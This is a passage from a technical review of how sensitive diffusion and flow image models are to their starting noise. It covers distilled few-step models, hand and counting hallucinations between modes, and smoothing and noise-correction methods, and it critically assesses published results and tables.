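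The largest movement in a single step averaged 0.53 for ordinary prompts and 0.57 for unusual ones, about twice the typical movement. It was larger for the unusual prompt in only 57% of the paired trials, so the difference in sudden jumps is small. Two unrelated images were about 0.95 apart, so a movement of 0.53 is more than half that distance. Steps with such large movements are good candidates for bisection, but the experiment stopped at 20 steps, too few to tell a steep region from a gradual transition.

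Liang and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Turbo, a few-step version. In Turbo, the correlation between complexity and detail was 0.34 for ordinary prompts and 0.16 for unusual ones, a smaller gap than in the slower model. They present this as evidence that training causes the decoupling. However, their figures for the slower model are for the Medium version, and Stability AI distilled Turbo from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so the two models may differ in size as well as training. The comparison also doesn't show which model is steeper.

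### Distilled networks respond more strongly at each step

Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, measured the response of single sampling steps. They mixed each of 500 photographs with noise at a random level and gave the result to the network with an empty prompt. Then they changed the noisy array in several random directions, each time by about a thousandth of its length, and recorded the largest ratio of the change in velocity to the change in the array. The table shows the median of this ratio in the few-step model relative to the slower one.

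| Slower model | Few-step model | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-schnell | 4.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 1.81 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FLUX SCFM | 1.01 |

FLUX.1-schnell and Turbo come from adversarial distillation, which trains the student partly against a network trained to recognise its outputs as generated. Ziv and Sharif made FLUX SCFM themselves with a lighter method, which adds a small set of trainable weights to FLUX.1-dev and trains the model to cover in one long step what would otherwise take two shorter ones. This student was no more sensitive than its teacher. The FLUX.1-schnell figure needs careful interpretation because its developer, Black Forest Labs, has not disclosed its teacher model.

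The FLUX.1-schnell result hardly depends on the settings. It stayed between 4.70 and 4.79 with 4, 8 or 16 random directions. With changes ten times smaller it was 4.88, and with changes ten times larger it was 3.72.

Ziv and Sharif describe these numbers as estimates of a Lipschitz constant, but they are closer to an average over directions. At 1024×1024 pixels, the arrays in these models have 262,144 values. With that many dimensions, all random directions give nearly the same slope, so the largest of eight is close to the mean. Suppose the velocity has a slope of 1 in every direction except one, where it has a slope of 100. A random unit vector has a component of about 1/512 in the steep direction, so the slope measured along it would be only 1.02. The increase in FLUX.1-schnell must therefore involve many directions, and a change confined to a few would not show up in these estimates.

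Sensitivity was greatest at high noise, with σ near 1, in the few-step models, while the slower models had the opposite trend. Much of this difference comes from what each network is trained to do. At σ = 1 the array contains no trace of a picture, so a flow model's best clean estimate is the same average picture for every noise. The velocity is the noise minus that average, so its slope is exactly 1. A one-step student has to produce a finished picture from the same array. Its estimate must be a lion for some noises and a mountain for others, so it is sensitive at this noise level even though its teacher is not.

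Division by σ explains the teacher's trend at low noise. The velocity equals (x_σ − x̂₀)/σ, where x_σ is the noisy array and x̂₀ is the clean estimate. If a little random noise is added to x_σ and the network correctly leaves it out of the clean estimate, all of that noise appears in the numerator. At σ = 0.1, dividing by σ makes that noise 10 times larger.

### A limit that falls with the number of steps

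Regmi and Li (2026), in *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They assume that the velocity has a Lipschitz constant of at most L at every noise level. An ordinary sampler with n equal steps moves the array by 1/n times the velocity at each one. Two arrays a distance d apart can therefore be at most (1 + L/n)d apart after one step. After all n steps, the slope of the whole map is at most

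(1 + L/n)ⁿ

As n grows, this rises towards e^L, the limit for infinitely small steps. Regmi and Li conclude that a model with fewer steps has a lower Lipschitz constant and can represent fewer kinds of map.

Regmi and Li use this to explain a pattern in their own results. Their training method requires the few-step model to stay close to the slow model's whole path. On ImageNet, with one of their training mixes, it improved the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) from 15.7 to 13.9 for four-step generation, compared with an earlier, looser method, but worsened it from 17.4 to 19.3 with two steps and from 31.7 to 37.7 with one. They suggest that the one-step and two-step models can't be steep enough to satisfy the stricter requirement. When they combined the methods, using the looser one for the runs with the fewest steps, they got the best scores at every number of steps. This fits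 their explanation, but it would also fit any other reason why the stricter objective is harder to optimise with long steps. They didn't measure any slopes, leaving that to future work.

The calculation compares upper limits, and the actual slopes may be in a different order. For example, the velocity v(x) = −3x has L = 3. With infinitely small steps, the distance between two points shrinks to e⁻³, or 5%, of its original value. A single step moves x to x − 3x = −2x, which doubles the distance. Both results are within their limits, which are 20 and 4, but the one-step map is 40 times as steep.

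For an undistilled image model, though, the conclusion is right in the extreme case of a single step. An ideal flow model that takes one step from pure noise produces the same average picture whatever the noise, so the slope of its map is zero. This also makes it useless as a generator. Regmi and Li report that a standard flow model's distance score on ImageNet worsens from 105 with four steps to 326 with one.

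### Fewer steps, each of them steeper

The two results are compatible because distillation changes L. The limit describes how the number of steps matters when L is fixed, while Ziv and Sharif found that strongly distilled networks respond more steeply than slower ones. The middle column below gives the highest slope that n steps allow when L is 12. The right-hand column gives the smallest L that would allow a slope of about 54,000, the maximum for the two-Gaussian map from earlier.

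| Steps | Highest possible slope if L = 12 | L needed for a slope of 54,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 54,000 |
| 2 | 49 | 460 |
| 4 | 256 | 57 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 23 |
| 50 | 47,000 | 12.2 |
| Infinitely many | 163,000 | 10.9 |

A student that kept its teacher's L would lose nearly all the steepness. To keep the steepness with four steps instead of 50, it needs an L about 4.7 times as large. (The similarity to the 4.78 measured for FLUX.1-schnell is accidental. The table describes one steep direction in a toy example, and the measurement averages over random directions in a real model.)

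A larger L at each step doesn't guarantee a steeper map, either. Slopes multiply fully only if every step stretches in the same direction. If the first step stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a tenth, and the second step does the reverse, the two together leave all distances unchanged, even though each step alone looks very sensitive. Ziv and Sharif also tested arrays made from photographs at isolated noise levels, so their measurements don't show how the stretching accumulates in a run.

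Salmona and colleagues' lower bound on steepness doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a four-step student that matched its teacher's distribution exactly would need to be as steep as that distribution requires. This is a reason to expect that good students keep their steep regions, but it doesn't guarantee it, because a student that matches only approximately could be much less steep.

### The same strength in a different direction

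A third group, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports in *Restoring Initial Noise Sensitivity in Text-to-Image Distillation via Geometric Alignment* that distillation makes models less sensitive to the starting noise, so they often generate similar pictures from different noises. The group attributes this to training that matches the student's output to the teacher's at one noise at a time, which encourages the student to average over several possible pictures and makes its output change less with the noise.

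Their direct measurements, however, suggest that distillation caused almost no flattening but changed the direction of the model's response. They made the same small change to the input of PixArt-α, a text-to-image model, and of a student trained from it with a distillation method called TDM, then compared the changes in the outputs. The student's responses were 0.98 times as strong as the teacher's, but the cosine similarity between the two responses was only 0.012, which means they were nearly perpendicular. For example, a change that turned a head in the teacher's picture would have had an unrelated effect about as large in the student's.

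Huang and colleagues add a training term that penalises differences between the two models' responses to the same nudge. This raised the cosine similarity to 0.014 and the relative strength to 0.99, both tiny improvements. They also report a fall in the mean squared difference between the responses, from 0.0003 to 0.0002. Since the strengths and angles barely changed, this difference should have stayed about the same, so the drop may be mostly rounding. The benefit is more obvious in their example pictures, where the ordinary student's changes look weaker and less structured than the teacher's, and the retrained student's look much closer to the teacher's.

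These results and the increase that Ziv and Sharif found can both be correct, because the studies differ in their models, distillation methods and measured outputs. For students that take several steps, Huang and colleagues define the input as a partly noisy array rather than only the starting noise, so their numbers may also describe single steps. Independent noises are also far apart, so the similarity of their pictures shows the effect of large changes in the noise rather than small ones. A map from noise to pictures can have little variety overall and still contain a very steep boundary between two of the few pictures it generates.

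At least one trait of a model's sensitivity seems to survive distillation. In *A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models*, Mu (2026) tested five slow models and 18 distilled students. Before every step, Mu shifted the noisy array's average, added random noise to the array or rescaled it, then measured how much each alteration changed a large set of generated pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, a small or moderate shift in the average had more effect than the other two alterations. The same was true of their students, Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell. None of the models that predict noise instead of velocity showed this pattern consistently, not even PixArt-α, which reads prompts with the same kind of text network as Stable Diffusion 3.5.

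Mu's measure compares types of change within one model, so it doesn't show whether a student is more sensitive than its teacher. It also compares whole sets of pictures. If a change to the noise turned ten lions into mountains and ten mountains into lions, the set would look much the same, and the measure would miss all twenty crossings.

### Bisecting a teacher and its student

Running a bisection search on both a teacher and its student would measure the slope of each model's whole map from noise to picture. FLUX.1-dev and FLUX SCFM are a suitable pair because the teacher is known, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Turbo would add a strongly distilled student. Both models in a pair would get the same prompt and the same two starting noises, and the search would continue until the secant slope stopped rising. A search with 20 bisections takes 1,100 network runs in FLUX.1-dev at 50 sampling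 steps per picture, but only 88 in a four-step student.

One search per model would not be enough, because the student's boundary may lie elsewhere and the path may cross it at a different angle. Averaging over searches between a hundred pairs of noises would remove much of this variation. In a four-step model, differentiating through the whole run at the boundary to calculate the steepest slope across all directions is also feasible.

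Numerical precision is a bigger problem here than in Stable Diffusion 1.5 because many newer models normally run in bfloat16. This 16-bit format stores numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.008, eight times as coarse as half precision. Most entries of the noise would stop changing after about seven halvings, so the search needs single precision in both models. Some few-step samplers also add fresh noise between steps, and that noise would have to be the same in every run.

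One could test Regmi and Li's argument directly with a shortcut model, the type they trained. It takes the step size as an input, so the same network can generate in 1, 2, 4 or up to 128 steps. Measuring L at each step size would show whether it stays constant, as their comparison assumes, and bisection would show whether the slope of the whole map falls in shorter runs. The experimenter should also count the pictures that show neither subject. If the slope falls and these pictures become more common, the short runs are blurring the boundary. If the slope falls and one subject disappears, they are losing a mode. If L rises enough to keep the slope the same, a few steeper steps are producing the same sensitivity as a long run.

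## Faulty images generated near boundaries

A continuous generative map can't jump from an image of a lion to one of a mountain. Any path between their starting noises must pass through noises that give something in between, even if that stretch is extremely short. Sometimes the result is a good picture, such as a lion on a hillside. But if the two images show a hand with one finger in different positions, the image in between could show the finger in both positions, giving the hand six fingers.

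Researchers call such faults hallucinations. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a kind that is easy to verify, in which a picture is clear enough for its objects to be counted but shows a number of them that never occurs in the training data. One of the training sets has 5,050 photographs of hands, all with exactly five fingers. The rate of wrong counts was only weakly correlated with standard measures of picture quality, so a model can score well on those measures and still generate hands with six fingers. *RODS* (2025) lists missing fingers, implausible finger structure, abnormal palms and multiple hands among the faults in generated pictures of hands.

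Outside such controlled datasets, an image isn't faulty just because it's novel. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some blends of modes are harmless, and that users sometimes want combinations that aren't in the training data.

### Mode interpolation

An early explanation is mode interpolation, described by Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. In mode interpolation, a model generates a weighted average of two likely points, θx + (1−θ)y, where real data have practically no density. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow Gaussians, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with standard deviation 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it essentially never occurs in the data, yet some of the 100 million numbers the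 model generated fell in the gaps between the Gaussians.

The cause appeared to be the network's smoothness. At low noise, the correct clean estimate is almost a step function, close to 1 on one side of the midpoint and close to 2 on the other. The network learned a more gradual curve, so arrays near the midpoint got clean estimates that were also near the midpoint. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact score, the interpolated values disappeared. Their sampler added fresh noise, but a deterministic one would have the same problem because, by the percentile formula, its map would need a slope above 10²⁰ between neighbouring modes.

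Interpolation became rarer with more training data and more sampling steps. Moving the third mode from 3 to 4 also made it rarer, even though a wider gap requires a steeper map. This is probably because distant modes separate at a higher noise level, so arrays have more of the run left to move out of the gap.

They then trained a model on pictures with three columns, the first of which could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated ones did. Averaging pixel by pixel would give two grey squares, so Aithal and colleagues propose that the averaging happens in the network's internal representation instead. In a two-dimensional plot of that representation, pictures with two squares lay between pictures with one square near the top and pictures with one near the bottom. This is only suggestive,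 because t-SNE, the plotting method, keeps neighbours together but distorts larger distances. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with six to eight fingers, which they regard as the same phenomenon.

In faulty runs, the model's estimates of the clean image were still changing at a stage when those in good runs had settled. A filter based on this variance removed 95% of the faulty shape pictures and kept 95% of the good ones. On about 130 pictures of hands labelled by eye, it removed 80% of the faulty ones and kept 81% of the good ones.

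*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) builds on this explanation and examines whether sharpening the score between modes can prevent faults.

### How a deterministic sampler gets stuck

The sampler also affects how many faults appear. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, analyse this for mixtures of well-separated Gaussians. They divide the noisy array by √ᾱ, which keeps the modes in fixed positions. With time measured on a suitable scale, the deterministic sampler then follows

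dy/du = μ̂(y) − y

where μ̂(y) is the average of the mode centres, weighted by how probable each mode is given y. Late in the run, two modes usually dominate this average, so it lies almost exactly on the line segment between them. The motion then has two parts:

1. The array's distance from the segment shrinks exponentially. The array enters a thin tube around the segment and stays there.
2. Along the segment, let ξ be 0 at one mode and 1 at the other. Then dξ/du ≈ γ(ξ) − ξ, where γ is the probability of the mode at ξ = 1.

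If the modes are equally common, γ is ½ at the midpoint, so an array exactly there doesn't move. One slightly off centre moves away at a rate proportional to its distance from the midpoint, with the factor

λ = ℓ²/(4σ̃²) − 1

Here ℓ is the distance between the modes and σ̃ is the spread of each mode, including the remaining noise. The midpoint therefore repels arrays, but the run may end before they move far from it. If Λ is an upper limit on the rate of escape and τ is the remaining time, an array that starts within ϑe^(−Λτ) of the midpoint stays within ϑ of it.

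The growth factor that carries arrays away from the midpoint also separates neighbouring runs. A larger factor therefore makes the generative map steeper and means that fewer runs end near the midpoint.

The proof covers only a very small radius. This radius, ϑ, is measured as a fraction of the distance between the modes and must be less than λ_min/(2(1+λ_max)²). In the main experiment, neighbouring modes are 100 standard deviations apart, so λ reaches about 2,500 and ϑ must be below 0.0002. Runs got stuck within 0.15 of the midpoint in the experiments, so the theorem explains the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the region.

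Fresh noise helps because its random pushes move the array off centre, and the repulsion then carries it towards a mode. Ashiq and colleagues bound the chance of ending near the midpoint by adding two probabilities. One is the chance that the array never leaves a neighbourhood twice as wide, which falls exponentially as the total fresh noise grows. The other is the chance that it leaves and comes back, which falls exponentially with the strength of the repulsion.

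Both samplers were tested with the same trained network on 25 Gaussians arranged in a square grid. An output counted as faulty if it lay more than five standard deviations from every mode but close to a line segment joining two of them. The table covers 100,000 runs. A run counts as near the midpoint if, at some point in the last 11 steps, its distance from the midpoint between two modes was at most 0.35 times the distance between those modes.

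| | DDIM | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| Runs that came near a midpoint | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Faulty outputs among those runs | 73.5% | 10.3% |
| Faulty outputs among other runs | 0.6% | 0.1% |

DDIM came near a midpoint more often than DDPM did, but the larger difference was that it moved away from it less often. Taking more DDIM steps didn't remove the difference, while adding a few DDPM steps at the end reduced the faults. DDIM also made more mistakes with pictures that should contain exactly three triangles. Fu and colleagues similarly found that raising the number of steps from 25 to 100 often failed to correct the number of fingers, though it helped with simpler objects.

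Ashiq and colleagues argue against blaming the smoothed score alone, since their mechanism also exists with the exact score. But they acknowledge that with the exact score both samplers would have a fault rate of zero, because they would produce the same distribution. The observed faults therefore require network errors, and fresh noise affects how many of those errors reach the output. Their analysis also supports part of the older explanation, since network error can weaken the repulsion or turn the midpoint into a point that attracts arrays.

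### Instability around one starting noise

If faults come from the region between modes, the picture should be unusually sensitive to its starting noise there. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested this with a measure they call local manifold instability:

LMI(z) = Var[G(z + ε)], where ε ~ N(0, β²I)

A diffusion model's sensitivity at a starting noise z can be estimated by adding small Gaussian changes to z, generating an image from each result, and adding up the variances of all the pixel values across those images.

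For small enough β, the map is nearly linear, with Jacobian matrix J. The covariance of the outputs is then about β²JJᵀ, and its diagonal adds up to β² times the sum of the squared stretching factors r₁, r₂ and so on (the singular values of J). Sobieski and colleagues assume that only the d largest factors matter, which gives their proposition:

LMI(z) ≈ β² · (r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²)

The number d is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the generated picture can vary. For example, if the hand in a picture could only move sideways and get lighter or darker, d would be 2.

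Instability can therefore rise for two reasons. The picture may vary more in acceptable ways, such as the hand's position, or it may vary in an additional direction, such as having an extra finger. Only the additional direction suggests a fault, so Sobieski and colleagues also estimate the number of directions, d, separately. They add a little noise to the finished picture and measure the network's squared error in predicting that noise. The network can detect noise that makes the picture implausible, but it can't detect noise that only turns the picture into a slightly different plausible one. Each direction of plausible variation adds about 1 to the expected error, so the total is roughly d.

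The researchers generated 128 images of hands with a deterministic 40-step sampler, and a person labelled the faulty ones. Instability, estimated from 32 small changes to each starting noise, identified faults slightly better than the variance filter of Aithal and colleagues, and dimension did better than both. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same images to choose the best noise levels for the dimension and variance measures.

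On other collections, all three measures were much weaker. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Collection | Variance during the run | Instability | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Simple shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The size of the changes also matters. The hand model starts from noise with a standard deviation of 80, so a β of 2 is a change of 2.5%. The test on simple shapes used a β of 5. If that model's starting noise had the usual standard deviation of 1, the change was five times as large as the noise, and the result doesn't measure local sensitivity.

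### Fewer faults after lowering the dimension

Sobieski and colleagues also tried to prevent faults. Their method, Intrinsic Quenching, calculates which change to the partly denoised array would lower the estimated dimension, and shifts the array in that direction during part of the run, usually near the end. People then checked the pictures for faults without knowing which method had produced each one.

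| Pictures | Faulty, ordinary sampling | Faulty, Intrinsic Quenching |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, diffusion model | 29.3% | 9.0% |
| Hands, flow model | 43.8% | 7.8% |
| Human faces | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Animal faces | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3% | 10.2% |
| Simple shapes | 25.8% | 9.4% |
| Hands, SDXL | 77.1% | 53.1% |

The improvement is within the margin of error for animal faces but large for hands. The method increased the diffusion model's sampling time from 2.8 to 19 seconds, though a faster version took 3.9 seconds and still reduced the fault rate to 13.5%.

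The SDXL test used only 64 pictures per method and a prompt chosen because it often produced bad hands. No single setting corrected every type of fault. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that in a model with such varied output, a high dimension might come from an extra finger or from an elaborate background behind a normal hand.

This experiment doesn't show that sensitivity causes faults. According to the researchers' analysis, lowering the dimension also pushes pictures towards peaks of the probability density, and so out of the gaps between modes. This shift could remove faults whether or not the sensitivity changed, and the researchers don't report how unstable the corrected pictures are.

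### Sensitive noises that give good pictures

Moving images that fall between modes to the nearest mode should make the map from noise to image steeper. The bound from Salmona and colleagues implies that halving the share of outputs in the gap doubles the minimum slope the map needs.

The map that rises in a straight line from −1 to +1 shows how this affects fault detection. The rise runs from z = −w to z = w, and every output between −1 and +1 counts as faulty. A noise counts as sensitive if it lies on the sloping part or within 0.025 of it, which is about the relative size of the changes in the hand experiment.

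| w | Slope | Faulty outputs | Faulty outputs among sensitive noises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 16% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.8% | 29% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.008% | 0.4% |

Sensitivity is a very reliable sign of a fault when the slope is 5. But when the slope is 10,000, nearly every sensitive noise gives a good picture, and its neighbours across the boundary give a different good one, as with the mountain and the lion.

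Within one model, faults can cluster at sensitive starting noises, but a model with steeper transitions can still produce fewer faults than one with gentler transitions. The simulated agents of Datres and colleagues fit this pattern, although the tasks with gentler transitions were also harder.

Instability is also a poor measure of slope at a very steep boundary. Once the changes to the noise are much wider than the transition, almost every output is one of the two good pictures. If those pictures are a distance D apart, the variance is at most about D²/4, whether the slope is ten thousand or a million. The proposition doesn't apply there because it assumes that the map is nearly linear over the range of the changes.

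Bisection could distinguish a wide faulty transition from a narrow clean one. A search could start with two noises that produce good hands in different poses, then look along the path between them for the points where a sixth finger appears and disappears. The distance between those points would be the width of the faulty stretch. If the search instead reached the limit of numerical precision with a good hand at each end and no faulty midpoints, it would have found a steep region that produces almost no faulty images along that path.

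## Attempts to make outputs more predictable

Some researchers retrain the model so that it responds more evenly to its starting noise. Others keep the model and correct the noise, or retrain only the decoder. CCS sets the average variety of a group of pictures, whereas the Decide-then-Render sampler of Duan and colleagues keeps pictures made in a few steps close to those from a full-length run.

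### Equal changes for equal steps

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Diffusion*, wanted every step of a given length in the noise space to change the picture by the same amount:

‖G(z + δ) − G(z)‖ = C · ‖δ‖

Training handles one noise level at a time, so they couldn't impose this rule on a whole sampling run. They applied a version of it to the clean estimate instead. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the clean estimate with respect to the noise in the mixture, and u a random direction of length 1 in picture space. The extra training penalty is

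(√(1−ᾱ) · ‖Jᵀu‖ − a)²

where a is a running average of the term before it. The penalty is lowest when the network responds equally strongly in every direction. Guo and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained them on 625,000 captioned pictures.

To test the result, they generated pictures for 500 prompts, using two noises per prompt and nine points between them. For each prompt, they computed the pixel distance between each picture and the next, then the standard deviation of those ten distances, which is zero when every step changes the picture by the same amount. The table also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID; lower is better).

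| Model | Unevenness | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.63 | 12.70 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 24.23 | 12.15 |
| Penalty weight 1 (default) | 16.54 | 12.11 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 11.51 | 17.44 |
| All model weights retrained | 11.52 | 27.27 |

A moderate penalty more than halved the unevenness without worsening FID, but stronger smoothing damaged the pictures. The default version also reconstructed photographs better after running DDIM backwards and then forwards, with a mean squared error of 0.109 instead of 0.176.

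However, the unevenness score provides little information about steep regions. Neighbouring noises in this test are about 20 apart. In the mountain-and-lion experiment of Lobashev and colleagues, the two noises were only about 0.002 apart, 10,000 times closer. If the picture jumps somewhere within an interval, the score is the same as if it had changed gradually. A path with ten equal jumps, one in each interval, would get a perfect score of zero. The score also falls when the pictures become more alike, since halving every difference halves the standard deviation.

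The whole map from starting noise to image can be steep even if the clean estimate changes smoothly at every noise level, because small stretches at successive steps multiply. Guo and colleagues argue instead that smoothness at every level should make the whole run smooth. Their derivation also treats a scale factor as constant, although it depends on the noise level. Their stated goal is a response to the noise proportional to √(1−ᾱ), but the penalty is lowest when the response is proportional to 1/√(1−ᾱ). The two agree at high noise but differ by a factor of ten at ᾱ = 0.9.

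### Preserving distances inside the network

In *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024) set out to fix a similar problem. On a spherical path between the starting noises for pictures of two men, their model unexpectedly generated a woman. They tried to make part of the network a scaled isometry, a map that multiplies all distances by the same constant. This part runs from the noisy array to the network's narrowest layer, whose contents, according to earlier work, track the meaning of the picture.

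Their penalty uses R = JᵀJ, corrected for the curvature of the shell on which the noises lie:

E[Tr(R²)] / E[Tr(R)]²

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. If R has two eigenvalues, both equal to 1, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the ratio rises to 2.5/4 = 0.625. Doubling both eigenvalues doesn't change the ratio, so the penalty evens out the stretching without limiting its strength.

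The map from the noisy array to the narrow layer cannot be a perfect isometry, because the layer is smaller than the array. In the models for 256×256 pictures, the array has 196,608 numbers and the layer has 32,768, so at least five sixths of the directions in the array have no first-order effect on the layer. The penalty can only even out the layer's response to the remaining directions.

Hahm and colleagues measured smoothness by perceptual path length. They took two nearby points on a path between noises, computed the LPIPS distance between their pictures and divided it by the square of the step. Averages before and after the training were as follows:

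| Pictures | Path length before | Path length after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 126 | 101 | 10.19 | 10.50 |
| Churches | 2,028 | 1,559 | 10.56 | 12.10 |
| Bedrooms | 4,515 | 3,809 | 11.95 | 12.02 |
| Celebrity faces | 648 | 455 | 15.89 | 16.18 |
| Celebrity faces, compressed | 439 | 397 | 10.79 | 11.46 |

Path length fell by 10% to 30%, and FID got worse every time.

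This measure can detect jumps better than the unevenness score can. LPIPS adds up squared differences, so where a picture changes gradually, making the step ten times smaller makes the LPIPS distance a hundred times smaller, and the ratio of distance to squared step size stays the same. If the path contains a jump narrower than the step, one tenth as many steps include the jump, but each contributes a hundred times as much, so the average grows tenfold. Measuring the path length at two step sizes would show whether the training had removed jumps or only smoothed the changes between them, but Hahm and colleagues report only one value for each model.

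### What smoothing costs

Perfect smoothing would make the map from noise to output multiply every distance by the same constant. Between spaces of the same dimension, such a map can only rotate, reflect, shift and scale the noise, so its outputs would form a single Gaussian cloud instead of separate modes. In the two-Gaussian example with s = 0.2, 38% of its outputs would fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where only 0.6% of the data lie.

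Partial smoothing involves the same trade-off in a milder form. A map must be steep in places to cover separate modes, so one that is too gentle will either produce pictures in the gap between them or drop a mode. FID can't distinguish these outcomes, because blurred pictures, impossible blends and missing subjects can all raise it. Recall, which estimates how much of the variety in real pictures a model can generate, would help identify missing subjects. Neither paper reports recall or any other separate measure of diversity.

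Hahm and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between picture quality and smoothness with an imagined generator that has memorised its training pictures and assigns a region of noise to each. It would have an excellent FID, but its output would change only in jumps as the noise changed. They conclude that quality and smoothness are separate goals, and that developers should set the penalty's strength to suit the task. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the shape of Gaussian noise and that of real picture collections, and leave reducing the trade-off to future work.

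Smooth Diffusion has a slightly better FID at its default setting, but smoothing may still have drawbacks. The training may have evened out the gradual parts of the map and left the steep boundaries unchanged, which would improve the score without reducing variety. Bisecting the same pairs of noises in the original and smoothed models would test this. If the secant slopes at the boundaries were lower in the smoothed model, one could then check whether it produces more in-between pictures or fewer kinds of subject.

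### One correction to the starting noise

*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* notes that some starting noises match a prompt well even under weak guidance, while others drift away from it under strong guidance. In *Determinism of Randomness*, Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) try to repair the less suitable noises without retraining the model.

Their explanation starts from the feature network, which reduces a picture to far fewer numbers than the noise contains. Small movements of the noise in most directions therefore leave the features unchanged to first order. They call these directions vertical and the remaining, sensitive ones horizontal. Two noises of equal length can give very different results because they differ along the sensitive directions.

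Finding those directions exactly would mean differentiating through the whole sampling run, so Yan and colleagues use a substitute:

1. Draw a starting noise z and run the network on it twice at a high noise level, with the prompt and without it.
2. Subtract the second output from the first. This difference, the prompt residual, is the same quantity that guidance exaggerates.
3. Remove the part of the residual that points along z, and scale the rest to length 1.
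4. Move z by 6 in that direction, restore its original length and sample as usual.

In FLUX.1-dev at 1024×1024 pixels, a starting noise has a length of about 512, so the correction moves it by only 1.2%.

Yan and colleagues compared the residual with random directions in six models, including one for video and one for 3D objects. A step along the residual moved the features 2.0 to 2.6 times as far as a step of the same length in a random direction. They also estimated a subspace of sensitive directions and found that it contained at least 96% of the residual's squared length. But they built the subspace from the residual itself and 32 random directions, then kept the 16 most sensitive combinations. A direction with twice the usual effect would almost certainly be kept, so the high percentage adds little to the first result.

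The twofold effect is also smaller than the theory might suggest. If only 512 of FLUX.1-dev's 262,144 directions mattered, and all mattered equally, a residual lying entirely within them would move the features about 23 times as far as a random direction would. There may be more than 512 sensitive directions, or the residual may only partly capture them. Large test steps could also hide some of the difference.

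In 48 tests on FLUX.1-dev, moving along the residual usually changed the match with the prompt more than moving in a random direction did, but it didn't reliably improve the match. When improvements counted as positive and losses as negative, the residual ranked on average at only the 53rd percentile of the random directions.

The full method still gave better pictures overall. PickScore, a model that predicts human preference, gave higher scores to pictures from the corrected noise in roughly 63% to 68% of matched cases for SDXL and 70% to 75% for FLUX.1-dev, depending on the prompt collection. In a survey, 432 adults chose the corrected version in 74% of comparisons. This share ranged from 55% for prompts about text and spatial relations to 92.5% for prompts about basic objects and colours.

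The weakest seeds also improved. Over 48 prompts with eight seeds each, the 20th-percentile score on HPSv3, another preference score, rose from 8.61 to 8.90, while the average rose from 10.47 to 10.67. With 32 seeds per prompt, the 20th-percentile score rose by only 0.09. The correction added about a tenth of a second to a 9.5-second run. Pictures from different seeds remained about as varied as before, as measured by both a feature distance and LPIPS.

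Strong guidance is the main limit on the correction. The corrected pictures scored about 11 on HPSv3 under moderate guidance, 6.0 to 6.3 under high and below −1 under extreme. Yan and colleagues warn that the correction can overshoot when guidance is strong. They give no scores for uncorrected noise at the same settings, so the guidance itself may account for much of the decline.

The correction can make a good result more likely, but it doesn't remove steep regions. It moves the noise a short distance and leaves the model and its boundaries unchanged. If the noise starts near a boundary, the correction may move it across.

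### A decoder that tolerates errors

In models that work on compressed pictures, the decoder can introduce its own faults. In *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace one weakness to the training of the encoder and decoder.

For each picture x, the encoder produces a mean code μ and a variance v, and the decoder receives a random code drawn from that small cloud. When v is small, the expected reconstruction error is approximately

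‖x − D(μ)‖² + v · T(μ)

where D is the decoder and T measures how strongly its output reacts to changes near μ. The encoder can reduce the error by shrinking v. Developers usually add a penalty against this, but they make it so weak that v fell to about 10⁻⁸ in one of the tests. The decoder then sees only exact codes during training, and a small sampling error can give it a code it has never learned to handle.

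Li and colleagues replace the usual penalty with λ/v, plus a tiny constant in the denominator. The sum v·T + λ/v is smallest at

v = √(λ/T)

Where the decoder is 100 times as sensitive by this measure, the variance is a tenth as large. Another penalty keeps the codes from growing too large.

With VA-VAE, a recent encoder and decoder, the new penalty improved FID from 22.27 to 19.42 for one generator and from 19.85 to 15.50 for another. Reconstructed photographs became slightly less accurate, with the peak signal-to-noise ratio dropping from 27.4 to 26.5 decibels. In the largest experiment, FID was 1.18, compared with 1.35 for the published VA-VAE system. Recall was 0.66, compared with 0.65, so there was no sign of lost variety. That experiment also used a different training algorithm, which may account for some of the improvement.

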